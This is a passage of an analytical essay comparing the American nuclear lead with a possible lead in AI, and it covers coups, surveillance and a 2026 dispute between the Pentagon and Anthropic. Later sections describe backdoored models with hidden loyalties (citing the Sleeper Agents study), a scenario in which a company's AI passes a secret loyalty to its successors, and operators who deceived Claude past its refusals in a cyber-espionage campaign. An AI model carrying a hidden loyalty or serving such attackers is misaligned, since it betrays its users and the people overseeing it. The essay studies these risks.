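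Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw wartime research for the government, had come much closer. In September 1944 they advised that other countries could catch up within four years. They knew that most of the science was already public. Many politicians and voters, by contrast, believed that a single "atomic secret" was all that kept the Soviet Union from building the bomb.

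### The hydrogen bomb

Truman responded to the Soviet test by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen. On 1 November 1952, the United States tested a thermonuclear device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, only nine months later.

How long this lead lasted depends on what one counts. The Soviet device of 1953 came nine months after the American device of 1952, but it was far weaker and got most of its energy from ordinary fission. The Soviet Union did not test a design comparable to the American one until November 1955, three years after the American test. But the American device weighed about 80 tons and needed a refrigeration plant, so no aircraft could carry it. The Soviet Union dropped its 1955 bomb from an aircraft, and the United States did not test a hydrogen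 bomb that way until the following May, so by this measure it was six months behind. The same problem arises when people measure how far apart two AI developers are.

The new weapons raised the total explosive power of the American arsenal fortyfold between 1953 and 1955, from 73 to 2,880 megatons, while the number of warheads doubled. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, lists the advances that were supposed to give the United States a lasting edge, from smaller warheads to more accurate missiles, and concludes that the Soviet Union eventually matched every one. Each Soviet success then gave the United States a reason to look for another advance.

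### Sputnik and the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile that could reach other continents, and on 4 October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch shocked Americans because they had assumed they led in technology, and because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city.

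In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The first American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union seems to have had about four operational launch pads, and America was ahead in missiles. The Soviet missile was huge and took hours to prepare for launch, so the Soviet Union had decided to wait for a better one.

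Within twelve years, American intelligence had underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb programme and greatly overestimated the Soviet missile programme. Both times it had little direct evidence and relied on assumptions about what the Soviet Union could do. Before 1949 analysts assumed that Soviet industry was too backward to build a bomb soon, and after Sputnik many assumed that it would build as many missiles as it could.

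Exaggeration was also useful to the armed services, whose rivalry Norris counts among the main causes of the arms race. In the mid-1950s a senior Army general put his service's requirement at 151,000 nuclear weapons, and the head of the Air Force's bomber command later wanted 10,000 missiles of a single type. The American stockpile more than tripled between 1957 and 1960 and peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The missile gap made this growth hard to oppose, but it does not explain all of it, because the government had begun to expand its bomb factories years before Sputnik.

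### Why the monopoly did not become domination

The United States got surprisingly little from being the only nuclear power. The Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it cut off the land routes to West Berlin. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected the bomb to strengthen his position in negotiations, but by late 1945 he had found that it did not, and he turned to proposals for international control.

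One explanation is that the United States had too few atomic bombs and could not deliver them reliably. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that in the late 1940s the Air Force had only about 30 bombers modified to carry them, and that a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one bomb. After General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force, he ordered a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949, and no crew completed the mission as planned.

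A shortage of bombs explains American restraint in 1946 better than in 1950. By then the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five, yet Truman did not use any when Chinese troops drove American forces back in Korea that winter. The United States had far more bombs than the Soviet Union throughout the 1950s. If a shortage had been the main restraint, the United States should have become bolder as the shortage ended.

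The Soviet army was another restraint. The United States had cut its forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million by 1947, while Western planners believed the Soviet Union had 175 divisions. They expected those divisions to overrun Western Europe within weeks if war broke out. This threat gave the Soviet Union a way to retaliate before it had an atomic bomb. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later argued that only about a third of the divisions were at full strength, so this may have been another exaggerated gap. But the estimate still affected how much planners expected to lose in a war.

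The best evidence about whether atomic bombs could have won a war comes from American officers. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed the US plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. Even if every bomb exploded on target, the committee expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40 per cent and kill about 2.7 million people. The committee did not think the attack alone would make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had recently survived a war that killed about ten times as many of its people.

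Moral objections also mattered, though it is hard to say how much. Truman told his advisers in 1948 that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. He kept the bombs in civilian custody even though the armed forces objected. But he had ordered the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he let the military plan for more. Allies were a restraint too. When Truman said in November 1950 that using the bomb in Korea was under consideration, the British prime minister flew to Washington to argue against it.

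Doubt about victory is the most convincing of these explanations for the monopoly years, because it restrained people who had no moral objection. The shortage of bombs and the strength of the Soviet army were reasons for that doubt. Moral restraint probably mattered more later, when a devastating attack was possible and Truman still chose not to launch one.

### The case for preventive war

Some Americans thought their country should attack before its advantage disappeared. Groves wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation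 for peace. A few days later the commandant of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if he were given the order.

The argument depends on how likely a later war is. Let C be the cost of a war now, K the higher cost of a war after the rival has armed, and q the chance that this later war will happen if nobody attacks now. An attack makes sense on these terms only if

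q × K > C, or q > C/K.

If a later war would do five times as much harm as one now, attacking now is justified only if the chance of the later war is more than 20 per cent. People who wanted to attack usually treated the later war as almost certain, so they could justify attacking even if they expected that war to be only slightly worse. We don't know what the chance really was, but the war did not happen.

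The Truman administration rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union in NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950. The paper estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to do grave damage to the United States in a surprise attack. But it judged that an American attack would not force the Soviet Union to surrender and would leave it able to dominate most of Europe and Asia. The paper also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that even a victory would make it harder to build a decent international order afterwards. It did allow for the United States to strike first if a Soviet attack was clearly about to begin.

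NSC-68 recommended a massive military build-up instead of preventive war. The Soviet Union had kept its bomb project secret partly to avoid giving the Americans a reason for such a build-up. Truman publicly disowned preventive war in September 1950, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. But President Eisenhower reconsidered it in 1953, as the hydrogen bomb made the future look more dangerous. His government formally ruled it out in 1954.

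### The Baruch Plan

For about a year after Hiroshima, the American government also considered giving up its monopoly. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, issued a plan that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had done much to shape. Under the plan, a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium mines and run every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its materials and factories in stages.

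The plan had a technical weakness. Oppenheimer's group hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding material that would make it useless for bombs, so that countries could safely run their own power plants. The group admitted that a skilled state might reverse the process. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and it never became a reliable safeguard.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and changed the plan. He wanted violators to face certain punishment, which no country could veto in the Security Council. He left mining to private companies, and he required a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources before the United States gave up anything important. The American military would have learned from the survey where to aim, and the United States could then have withdrawn from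 the plan.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal five days after Baruch presented his plan in June 1946. All countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and punish their own violators. The Security Council veto would stay. Only the United States had any weapons to destroy, so it would have disarmed in exchange for a promise it could not check. In December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

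Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to cause it. Many US officials wanted to keep the bomb to defend Europe and expected to stay ahead in any arms race. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and refused to let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

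Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. Shane Maddock sees the Baruch Plan as a propaganda ploy, while others put more weight on Baruch's vanity and his concern for private industry. The dispute over the veto probably didn't matter, because, as Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace observed at the time, if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, regardless of what the Security Council decided.

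Better diplomacy would not have solved the problem of inspection, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have analysed for arms control in general. An agreement is possible only if the least inspection that would reliably detect cheating is no more than a country can allow without exposing itself to attack. In 1946 reliable detection required extensive inspection, because a hidden factory could produce bombs that would decide a war. The Soviet Union could safely allow very little, since inspectors would have found targets for American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have changed the outcome, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or an already roughly equal balance of power.

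*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that states eventually reached narrower agreements to limit nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons. By then both superpowers had large arsenals, and neither had to give up its deterrent. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

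### Acceleration and lead in the comparison with AI

The Cold War offers little evidence about acceleration. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb sooner by concentrating money and people on one problem, but its researchers worked at human speed, so the four-year American lead in 1945 was worth about four years of normal progress. At a tenfold acceleration, the present American lead in AI, about seven months, would open a slightly larger gap of about five years of normal progress. But the leader would have only seven months to build something with that advantage, compared with the four years the United States had.

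The nuclear monopoly did not produce domination. If the estimates of the present lead and a tenfold acceleration are about right, that is a good reason to doubt that AI would. It is much weaker evidence about what a longer lead would do. At the same acceleration, a four-year lead would become a 36-year gap, and no state was that far ahead of its main rival in the Cold War.

AI could also speed up many fields at once. The atomic monopoly was worth so little largely because the bomb did nothing to stop Soviet tanks. A state with a broad lead from AI might improve its anti-tank weapons, intelligence and missile defences in the same few years. Its rival could not then rely on strength in one area to offset weakness in another.

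The history of the American nuclear lead fits the argument about AI better. Secrecy hid the weakness of the American arsenal from the American government and Soviet progress from American analysts. An advance inside a data centre would be harder to detect than the first Soviet test, which American aircraft discovered within days from radioactive debris in the air.

Stealing AI would also save a rival more time than stealing the bomb design did. Fuchs's information still left the Soviet Union with four years of mining, building and testing. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, who studied AI and national security at Harvard, pointed out in 2017 that someone who steals a cyberweapon's code has stolen the weapon itself. A stolen model still needs chips to run on, which are the nearest equivalent of uranium. CyberScoop, a trade publication, notes that data and algorithms are almost impossible to control,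 but only a few companies make advanced chips.

The American government paid for the atomic bomb, owned it and decided who could work on it. The project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate that private investment in American AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024. Companies own the results, so a president who wanted to offer AI for international control, as Truman offered the bomb, would first have to get control of it at home. Companies also sell AI to millions of customers, so giving it up would cost far more than giving up a weapon with no civilian market.

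In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe listed openness as another difference, because AI research was much more public than bomb research had been. That gap has since narrowed as companies have begun keeping their best methods and some of their best models to themselves. Zaidi and Dafoe also pointed out that the military value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can retaliate after any attack. Extra warheads then add little, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits. Nobody has found a similar point for AI, and a state that is behind may not feel safe at any level below its rival's.

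### Power and harmful use in the comparison

The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1948, so it could not have used them to answer an American attack or to stop the United States from pulling ahead. An AI leader's main rivals would already have nuclear weapons, so they would be harder to dominate than the Soviet Union was and could do far more damage if they panicked. This difference also makes the American debate on preventive war only a partial parallel. That debate was about whether the leader should attack before its advantage ended, but with AI the state that is behind may have the stronger reason to attack.

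The record on harmful use is mixed. After 1945 the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack, which gives some reason for comfort. But it had used the bomb on two cities within a month of the first test, in a war it was already winning. A state at war when it gains an advantage from AI may be less restrained than Truman was in 1948. Seeing what atomic bombs did to people also strengthened public support for controlling them, whereas a state might gain an advantage from AI before anyone had seen what it could do.

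The absence of nuclear war does not prove that the contest was safe. If the chance of war had been 5 per cent a year from 1949 to 1962, which would be unacceptably high, the chance of avoiding it for all 13 years would still have been 0.95^13, or about 51 per cent. Norris compares the American forces of the period, which were ready to launch within minutes, to a coiled spring, and thinks it very fortunate that the Soviet Union did not keep its own forces equally ready. He also considers it lucky that the Cuban Missile Crisis came in 1962, when only the United States had a mature nuclear force, and not later, when both sides did.

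## How the lead could be turned on a country's own people

AI could be much more useful than atomic bombs for controlling a country's own people, because it could take over the work of the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers now depend on. Atomic bombs gave American presidents no new power over Americans, because nobody can police a city with them.

### What refusal has done

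Romania's army ended Nicolae Ceauşescu's rule in December 1989 by refusing to keep using force. The political scientist Svolik recounts in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another town, and the crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him. He ordered the security forces to disperse it. Protests then spread across the country, and the army stopped obeying. Ceauşescu was arrested within three days, and soldiers shot him and his wife after a brief military trial.

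Civilians can refuse too. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a provincial official, chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants would not carry out his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days.

Dictators have more to fear from the people around them than from popular uprisings. Svolik studied 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by some means other than natural death or a constitutional process, such as an election. He could establish how 303 of them lost power.

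| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders are people from the leader's own circle, the government, or the forces that carry out repression. A dictatorship often survives the fall of its dictator. Leonid Brezhnev was an insider when he replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and the Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for another 27 years. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found that researchers who use changes of leader to measure changes of regime underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50 per cent.

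Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that, since the Cold War, coups have come to account for a smaller share of autocrats' exits and protest for a larger one. Military regimes made up less than 10 per cent of autocracies when the paper was written, compared with 38 per cent between 1940 and 1990. But protesters also depend on soldiers, because an uprising usually succeeds only if enough of them refuse to shoot.

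Rulers know this, and it leaves them with a dilemma that Svolik describes: an army strong enough to crush the opposition is also strong enough to remove the ruler. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who became president of Tunisia by ousting his predecessor in 1987, kept his army small and badly equipped, and it did not save him when mass protests came in 2011.

A few dictators have escaped the dilemma. Svolik calls them established autocrats, men such as Stalin and Saddam Hussein who gathered so much power that their allies could no longer threaten them. Stalin died of a stroke, and Saddam fell to a foreign invasion. Few rulers gain that much power, because their allies usually have several chances to stop them first, but AI might help a ruler gain it sooner.

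### How AI could remove the check

AI would probably replace office workers first. It could assess taxes, read intercepted messages, plan supply convoys and draft orders, so a ruler could dismiss officials who objected and lose little by it. Replacing soldiers and police officers also requires building robots and drones. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-enabled coups* that a few battalions, perhaps a few thousand soldiers, have been enough to seize power when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

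AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, starts with how people stage coups without AI. If a coup needs 20 commanders, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If machines replace all but three, it rises to 73 per cent. A smaller plot is also easier to keep secret. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of giving it away, a plot of 50 people stays secret about 8 per cent of the time, and a plot of three people 86 per cent.

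Real commanders base their decisions on what other commanders do, because joining a coup that fails can mean prison or death. One public refusal can lead to many more. This makes a human army less predictable than the calculation implies, since it can hold together completely or collapse in a day.

Someone then has to decide whom the machines obey. A soldier who has sworn an oath to a constitution has to work out what to do when a general's orders conflict with it. The makers of an AI system settle that conflict in advance. They might train it to follow the law, the chain of command, or one person, and whoever can change that choice changes every copy at once.

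Military AI could also work in the public's favour, because human refusal is an unreliable protection. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and China's leaders arrested him and sent the army in anyway. If designers trained military AI to refuse such an order, every copy would refuse, and a general could not replace one with a more willing one. The danger comes from who controls the training and how few people that might be.

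The last step is to find opponents before they organise. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of 16 million, and even more informants. A ruler with fewer helpers would struggle to check everyone a computer system flagged. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are organising resistance, and the system flags 99 per cent of the organisers and 1 per cent of everybody else. It will flag 990 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged is an organiser. More capable AI could do the checking by reading each suspect's messages and comparing them with their friends' messages.

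A government that knows who its opponents are still needs people willing to act against them. East Germany under the Stasi was among the most closely watched countries in the world when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989. Several thousand police officers and soldiers stood ready to stop the march, but their commanders let it pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

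### What facial recognition did in China

The best measurements of AI as a tool of political control come from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used a database built from news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They matched these events with contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with makers of facial-recognition AI, which they found among almost three million government purchasing contracts. They compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

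When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the figures normally vary, police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Beraja and colleagues also estimated the effect using only unrest predicted from the weather, which police purchases could not have influenced, and found a larger effect of between 0.35 and 0.38.

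It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places with more unrest buy more AI, and a simple comparison would make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather again, since some kinds of weather make protests more likely and the police can't control the weather. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, that weather should lead to less unrest where the police already have more AI.

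Police AI weakened the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a rise of one standard deviation in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the same rise increased unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. The reduction was more than half when the police had bought surveillance cameras along with the AI, but cameras alone had no such effect.

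Two checks support the result. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not weaken the weather's effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't arise because well-run or modern prefectures have fewer protests. Unrest in the previous quarter did not weaken the effect either.

The evidence is still not very strong. The main estimate comes in four versions, with different adjustments for local income, population and government revenue. In two of them it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest threshold in common use, which accepts a one-in-ten risk of a false alarm when there is no real effect. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI each prefecture had was not a matter of chance. Unrest is also very unevenly spread, with an average of 2.4 events per quarter and a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few turbulent places may strongly influence the results.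 Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

They also found that police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is a small move towards needing fewer people on the street, and it came from software that can do little more than match faces.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to more capable AI. The effect would probably be in the same direction, since a system that can also read messages and judge intentions should help the police at least as much as one that recognises faces. But the figure of a quarter does not carry over, because it describes a technology that assists human police, who still have to go to people's homes. It does not measure what would happen if machines did that too. Opponents would also adapt, for example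 by meeting without their phones.

The purchases also helped the companies. Within two years of a first security contract that followed local unrest, a company was producing about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary customers, and was three times as likely to start exporting. Repression can therefore help fund a country's lead in AI. The exports also let governments without such a lead buy these tools, since controlling their own people requires an advantage over those people but not over other states.

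### Three ways to make AI serve a few

Repression by an existing dictatorship is the simpler case. *AI-enabled coups* mostly examines how a small group could take power in a country that still has elections and courts, and describes three routes.

The most straightforward route is open loyalty to an institution's leader. A president or a general could have AI systems built to obey them personally and put those systems in jobs that people used to do. This can sound reasonable, because armed forces are supposed to obey their commanders, but it would remove the people in the chain of command who may refuse an illegal order.

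A system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users or the law but secretly serves somebody else. A person with access to a model's training could teach it to behave normally except in one situation, such as when it receives a particular message. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that this is technically possible. They trained a language model to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who didn't know the trigger would have had trouble finding it. But the model had no loyalty to anyone, and nobody has shown that a system could pursue a complicated political aim in secret for years.

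The other route is exclusive access, where a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and can use it before others know it exists. This is the domestic version of a lead between states. A company might be only a few months ahead, but plotters need to stay ahead of the authorities only until they have seized power.

### A head of government

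Late in the evening of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea tried to take extra powers, without AI, by declaring martial law and sending troops to the parliament. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out of the chamber. The soldiers moved slowly and avoided using much force, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. It ended about six hours after he declared it.

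Imagine a president who attempts the same thing ten years later, in a country that has been racing a rival power to adopt AI. The military has several thousand armed robots and drones, which the legislature funded during a crisis. The legislature could have prevented the danger then by funding the machines only on the condition that they obey the law rather than any one person.

The president's advisers now ask for a change to the software so that the machines treat the president's orders as final. They describe it as protection against mutiny. Engineers have to write the change, officers have to approve it, and officials have to sign the contract. Any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. This is probably the best opportunity to stop the plan, because people still have to do the work and the president can't yet force them.

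After that, a takeover gets harder to stop. The president dismisses troublesome officials and gives their work to AI, which also starts to read the opposition's communications. A court could order this to stop, but judges depend on other people to enforce their orders. When the president finally postpones an election and sends machines to surround the parliament, they don't move slowly as the Korean soldiers did. By then, only the commanders of human forces can prevent a takeover, and only if those forces remain strong enough and the commanders agree in time.

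### A company's leadership

A company has no army, so its leaders would have to take control of someone else's to seize power by force. Suppose that AI does nearly all the research at the leading AI company, and that the chief executive and two colleagues can give it instructions that no other employee sees. They tell it to put a hidden loyalty to them into the next model. That model helps train its successor and passes the loyalty on. Governments buy the later models to run communications, power grids and military drones. The three people then signal the models to obey them instead of the governments.

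The company's staff could stop this at the start if people other than the three plotters still review what goes into the training. If the AI has taken over that review, honest employees may have nothing to inspect. Customers get the next chance when they test the model, and even mediocre tests are worth repeating. If each new version has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, the probability that the loyalty gets through five versions undetected is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent.

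A government can also limit the damage by buying from several companies. If four suppliers each provide a quarter of the drones, plotters inside one supplier control only a quarter, leaving three-quarters that can be used against them. This protection fails if the suppliers all built their systems on the same underlying model, or if the plotters' AI can hack the other drones.

A president looks more likely than a company's executives to use advanced AI to seize control of a country. A head of government starts with legal authority, armed forces and a public used to obeying, and many elected leaders have stayed in power by force. The executives would have to deceive their own staff, several government agencies and probably foreign intelligence services for years. Their plan becomes plausible only if their AI is much better than everyone else's. A president could also work with a company that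 has the technology.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of who decides what a military AI system may refuse to do. Anthropic was supplying its Claude models on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon did not want a contractor to set such limits. Guariglia (2026) writes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the government began threatening the company with penalties in February. His employer, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, joined court briefs against the Pentagon's action.

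On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, which ruled differently.

In August, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was invalid under one law and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two laws define the risk differently, with the first covering sabotage by an "adversary" and the second covering manipulation by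 "any person". The Washington court concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public statements.

The Washington court's reasoning matters most for the argument about power. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused during an operation. Two of the three judges found that fear reasonable and held that the law didn't require bad intent by Anthropic. The third disagreed about intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), published in mid-November, adds that Anthropic had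 already resolved the refusals and was challenging the ruling.

The dispute was about contract terms, not an attempt to seize power, and the Pentagon had a serious point. A company with a veto over military operations would hold a great deal of unaccountable power, because voters can't remove its board as they can a government. Still, the case shows how a government might come to prefer AI systems that never refuse. On the court's reading, the Pentagon may exclude a model as a risk because it might disobey, even though soldiers have a duty to disobey unlawful orders.

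The case also shows that a company's refusal has limited effect. Anthropic kept its terms and lost the work to a competitor. TechRadar's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over “supply chain risk” designation* reports that OpenAI extended its own Pentagon contract, then quickly changed wording that would have permitted the uses Anthropic had objected to. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the deal. Having a competitor available weakened the effect of Anthropic's refusal, but public criticism restored part of it. Guariglia argues that Congress should protect people's privacy by law, so that it doesn't depend on which company holds the contract.

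### What would hold a ruler back

Institutions may have time to adapt. Armed forces and ministries adopt new technology slowly, and a legislature that sees armed robots arriving over ten years can decide who commands them and require audits. The South Korean parliament needed only a few hours to defeat a declaration of martial law that took it by surprise. But slow adoption protects institutions only if it is slow everywhere. A president's office could adopt AI faster than the legislature that is supposed to supervise it, and in an arms race with another country, legislators might agree to skip their own safeguards.

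Competition is a better protection against a plot inside one company than against a government. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had models of similar ability in 2026, so none could count on having much better AI than its investigators. Governments also divide force among several organisations. In the United States, state governors normally command the National Guard, although a president can take control of it. These divisions offer much less protection if every organisation's machines take instructions from the same source.

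Citizens will have AI as well, since open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which social media helped protest movements, and people could use AI to expose official lies, organise a strike or find out that the police are following them. But they would not have the government's chips, its files on everybody, or its weapons. Their AI would therefore help most in the early stages, when exposing a plan can still lead to its defeat, and much less once armed machines are in the street.

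### How long such rule could last

Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a regime's rule, has become very hard to reverse. No dictatorship so far has been permanent, and Svolik's figures suggest that removing the threat from insiders would not be enough to make one so. Suppose a dictator has a 6 per cent chance of falling in any year, and two-thirds of that risk comes from insiders. The dictator then has an even chance of lasting 11 years. If AI removed only the risk from insiders, the yearly risk would fall to 2 per cent and the dictator would have an even chance of lasting 34 years, which some dictators have managed without AI.

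For a regime to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, its risk of falling in any year has to be about 0.1 per cent. AI would need to deal with nearly every cause of collapse at once, including the ruler's death. After the ruler died, AI might go on enforcing the same instructions, which no human successor has ever done faithfully for long. It might also stop people from discussing alternatives, so that after a generation few would know how to run the country any other way.

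Formal limits on the ruler would offer little protection by then. Svolik argues that rules bind a dictator only while his allies can credibly threaten to remove him. In China, term limits and collective decision-making constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led evenly balanced coalitions, but such institutions had not constrained Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping. If AI removes that threat, the rules may still formally exist but no longer constrain the ruler.

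Several things could still end such a regime. Somebody has to maintain the machines, and whoever can change the machines' instructions has the kind of leverage that generals have now. A ruler who replaces a thousand officers with ten engineers could have to fear the engineers instead. If the ruler dies, the heirs may fight over who gives the orders. A hacker or a software fault could also disable every copy of a system at once, which seldom happens to a human army.

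The AI might not be loyal to the people who use it to take over a country. A reader's comment on an online version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that these people have to trust the AI to seize power for them and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. A coup of this kind could therefore lead to something worse than the coup, rule by an AI that nobody controls.

Other countries could also intervene, as they did against 16 of the leaders in Svolik's count. They might invade, support the regime's opponents or refuse to sell it chips. A small state that had bought its surveillance system from abroad would be easy to pressure, since the seller could stop the updates. A regime that had nuclear weapons and made its own chips would have much less to fear.

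## What separates misuse from accident

If armed robots fire on a crowd, investigators will want to know whether somebody ordered it, because the remedies differ. The threat of prison may deter a general from giving such an order, but it won't fix software that mistakes umbrellas for rifles. Two questions usually separate misuse from accident.

1. Did the people in control intend the harm?
2. Did the system do what they wanted?

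The people in control are those directing the system when it does the harm, and they may not be the people who built it.

| Harm intended? | System did what they wanted? | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Misuse | Police use AI to find and jail the organisers of a peaceful protest |
| Yes | No | Misuse that goes wrong | A state's AI attacks an enemy's power grid and also cuts power to hospitals in a neutral country |
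| No | Yes | Often structural risk | AI accurately locates a rival's missiles, and the frightened rival attacks first |
| No | No | Accident | A self-driving car misreads the road and hits a pedestrian |

Karnofsky's definition of misuse includes harm done with technology that AI helped invent, so the questions apply to that technology too. A state might use AI to design a disease and get exactly what it asked for, but the disease could then mutate and kill the state's own citizens.

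Whether a harm is misuse or an accident depends first on people's intentions, not the AI system's. If an AI system deceived its operators and seized a power station, that would be an accident, because nobody who built or operated it meant it to happen. People can still be to blame for an accident. After the Chernobyl accident, a Soviet court sent the plant's director to prison.

### Two intrusions

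Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign the company detected in September 2025. The attackers used Claude against roughly thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while human operators chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

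This was misuse because the operators set out to steal information and Claude helped them. Claude sometimes failed them by inventing login details or presenting public information as secret. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, so the operators had to deceive it about the work's purpose. Claude was therefore acting against Anthropic's wishes, but at the operators' direction.

Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, based partly on what the company could see of its own product. If Anthropic is wrong, the case is still misuse, because criminals would also have meant harm. But it would be much weaker evidence about states.

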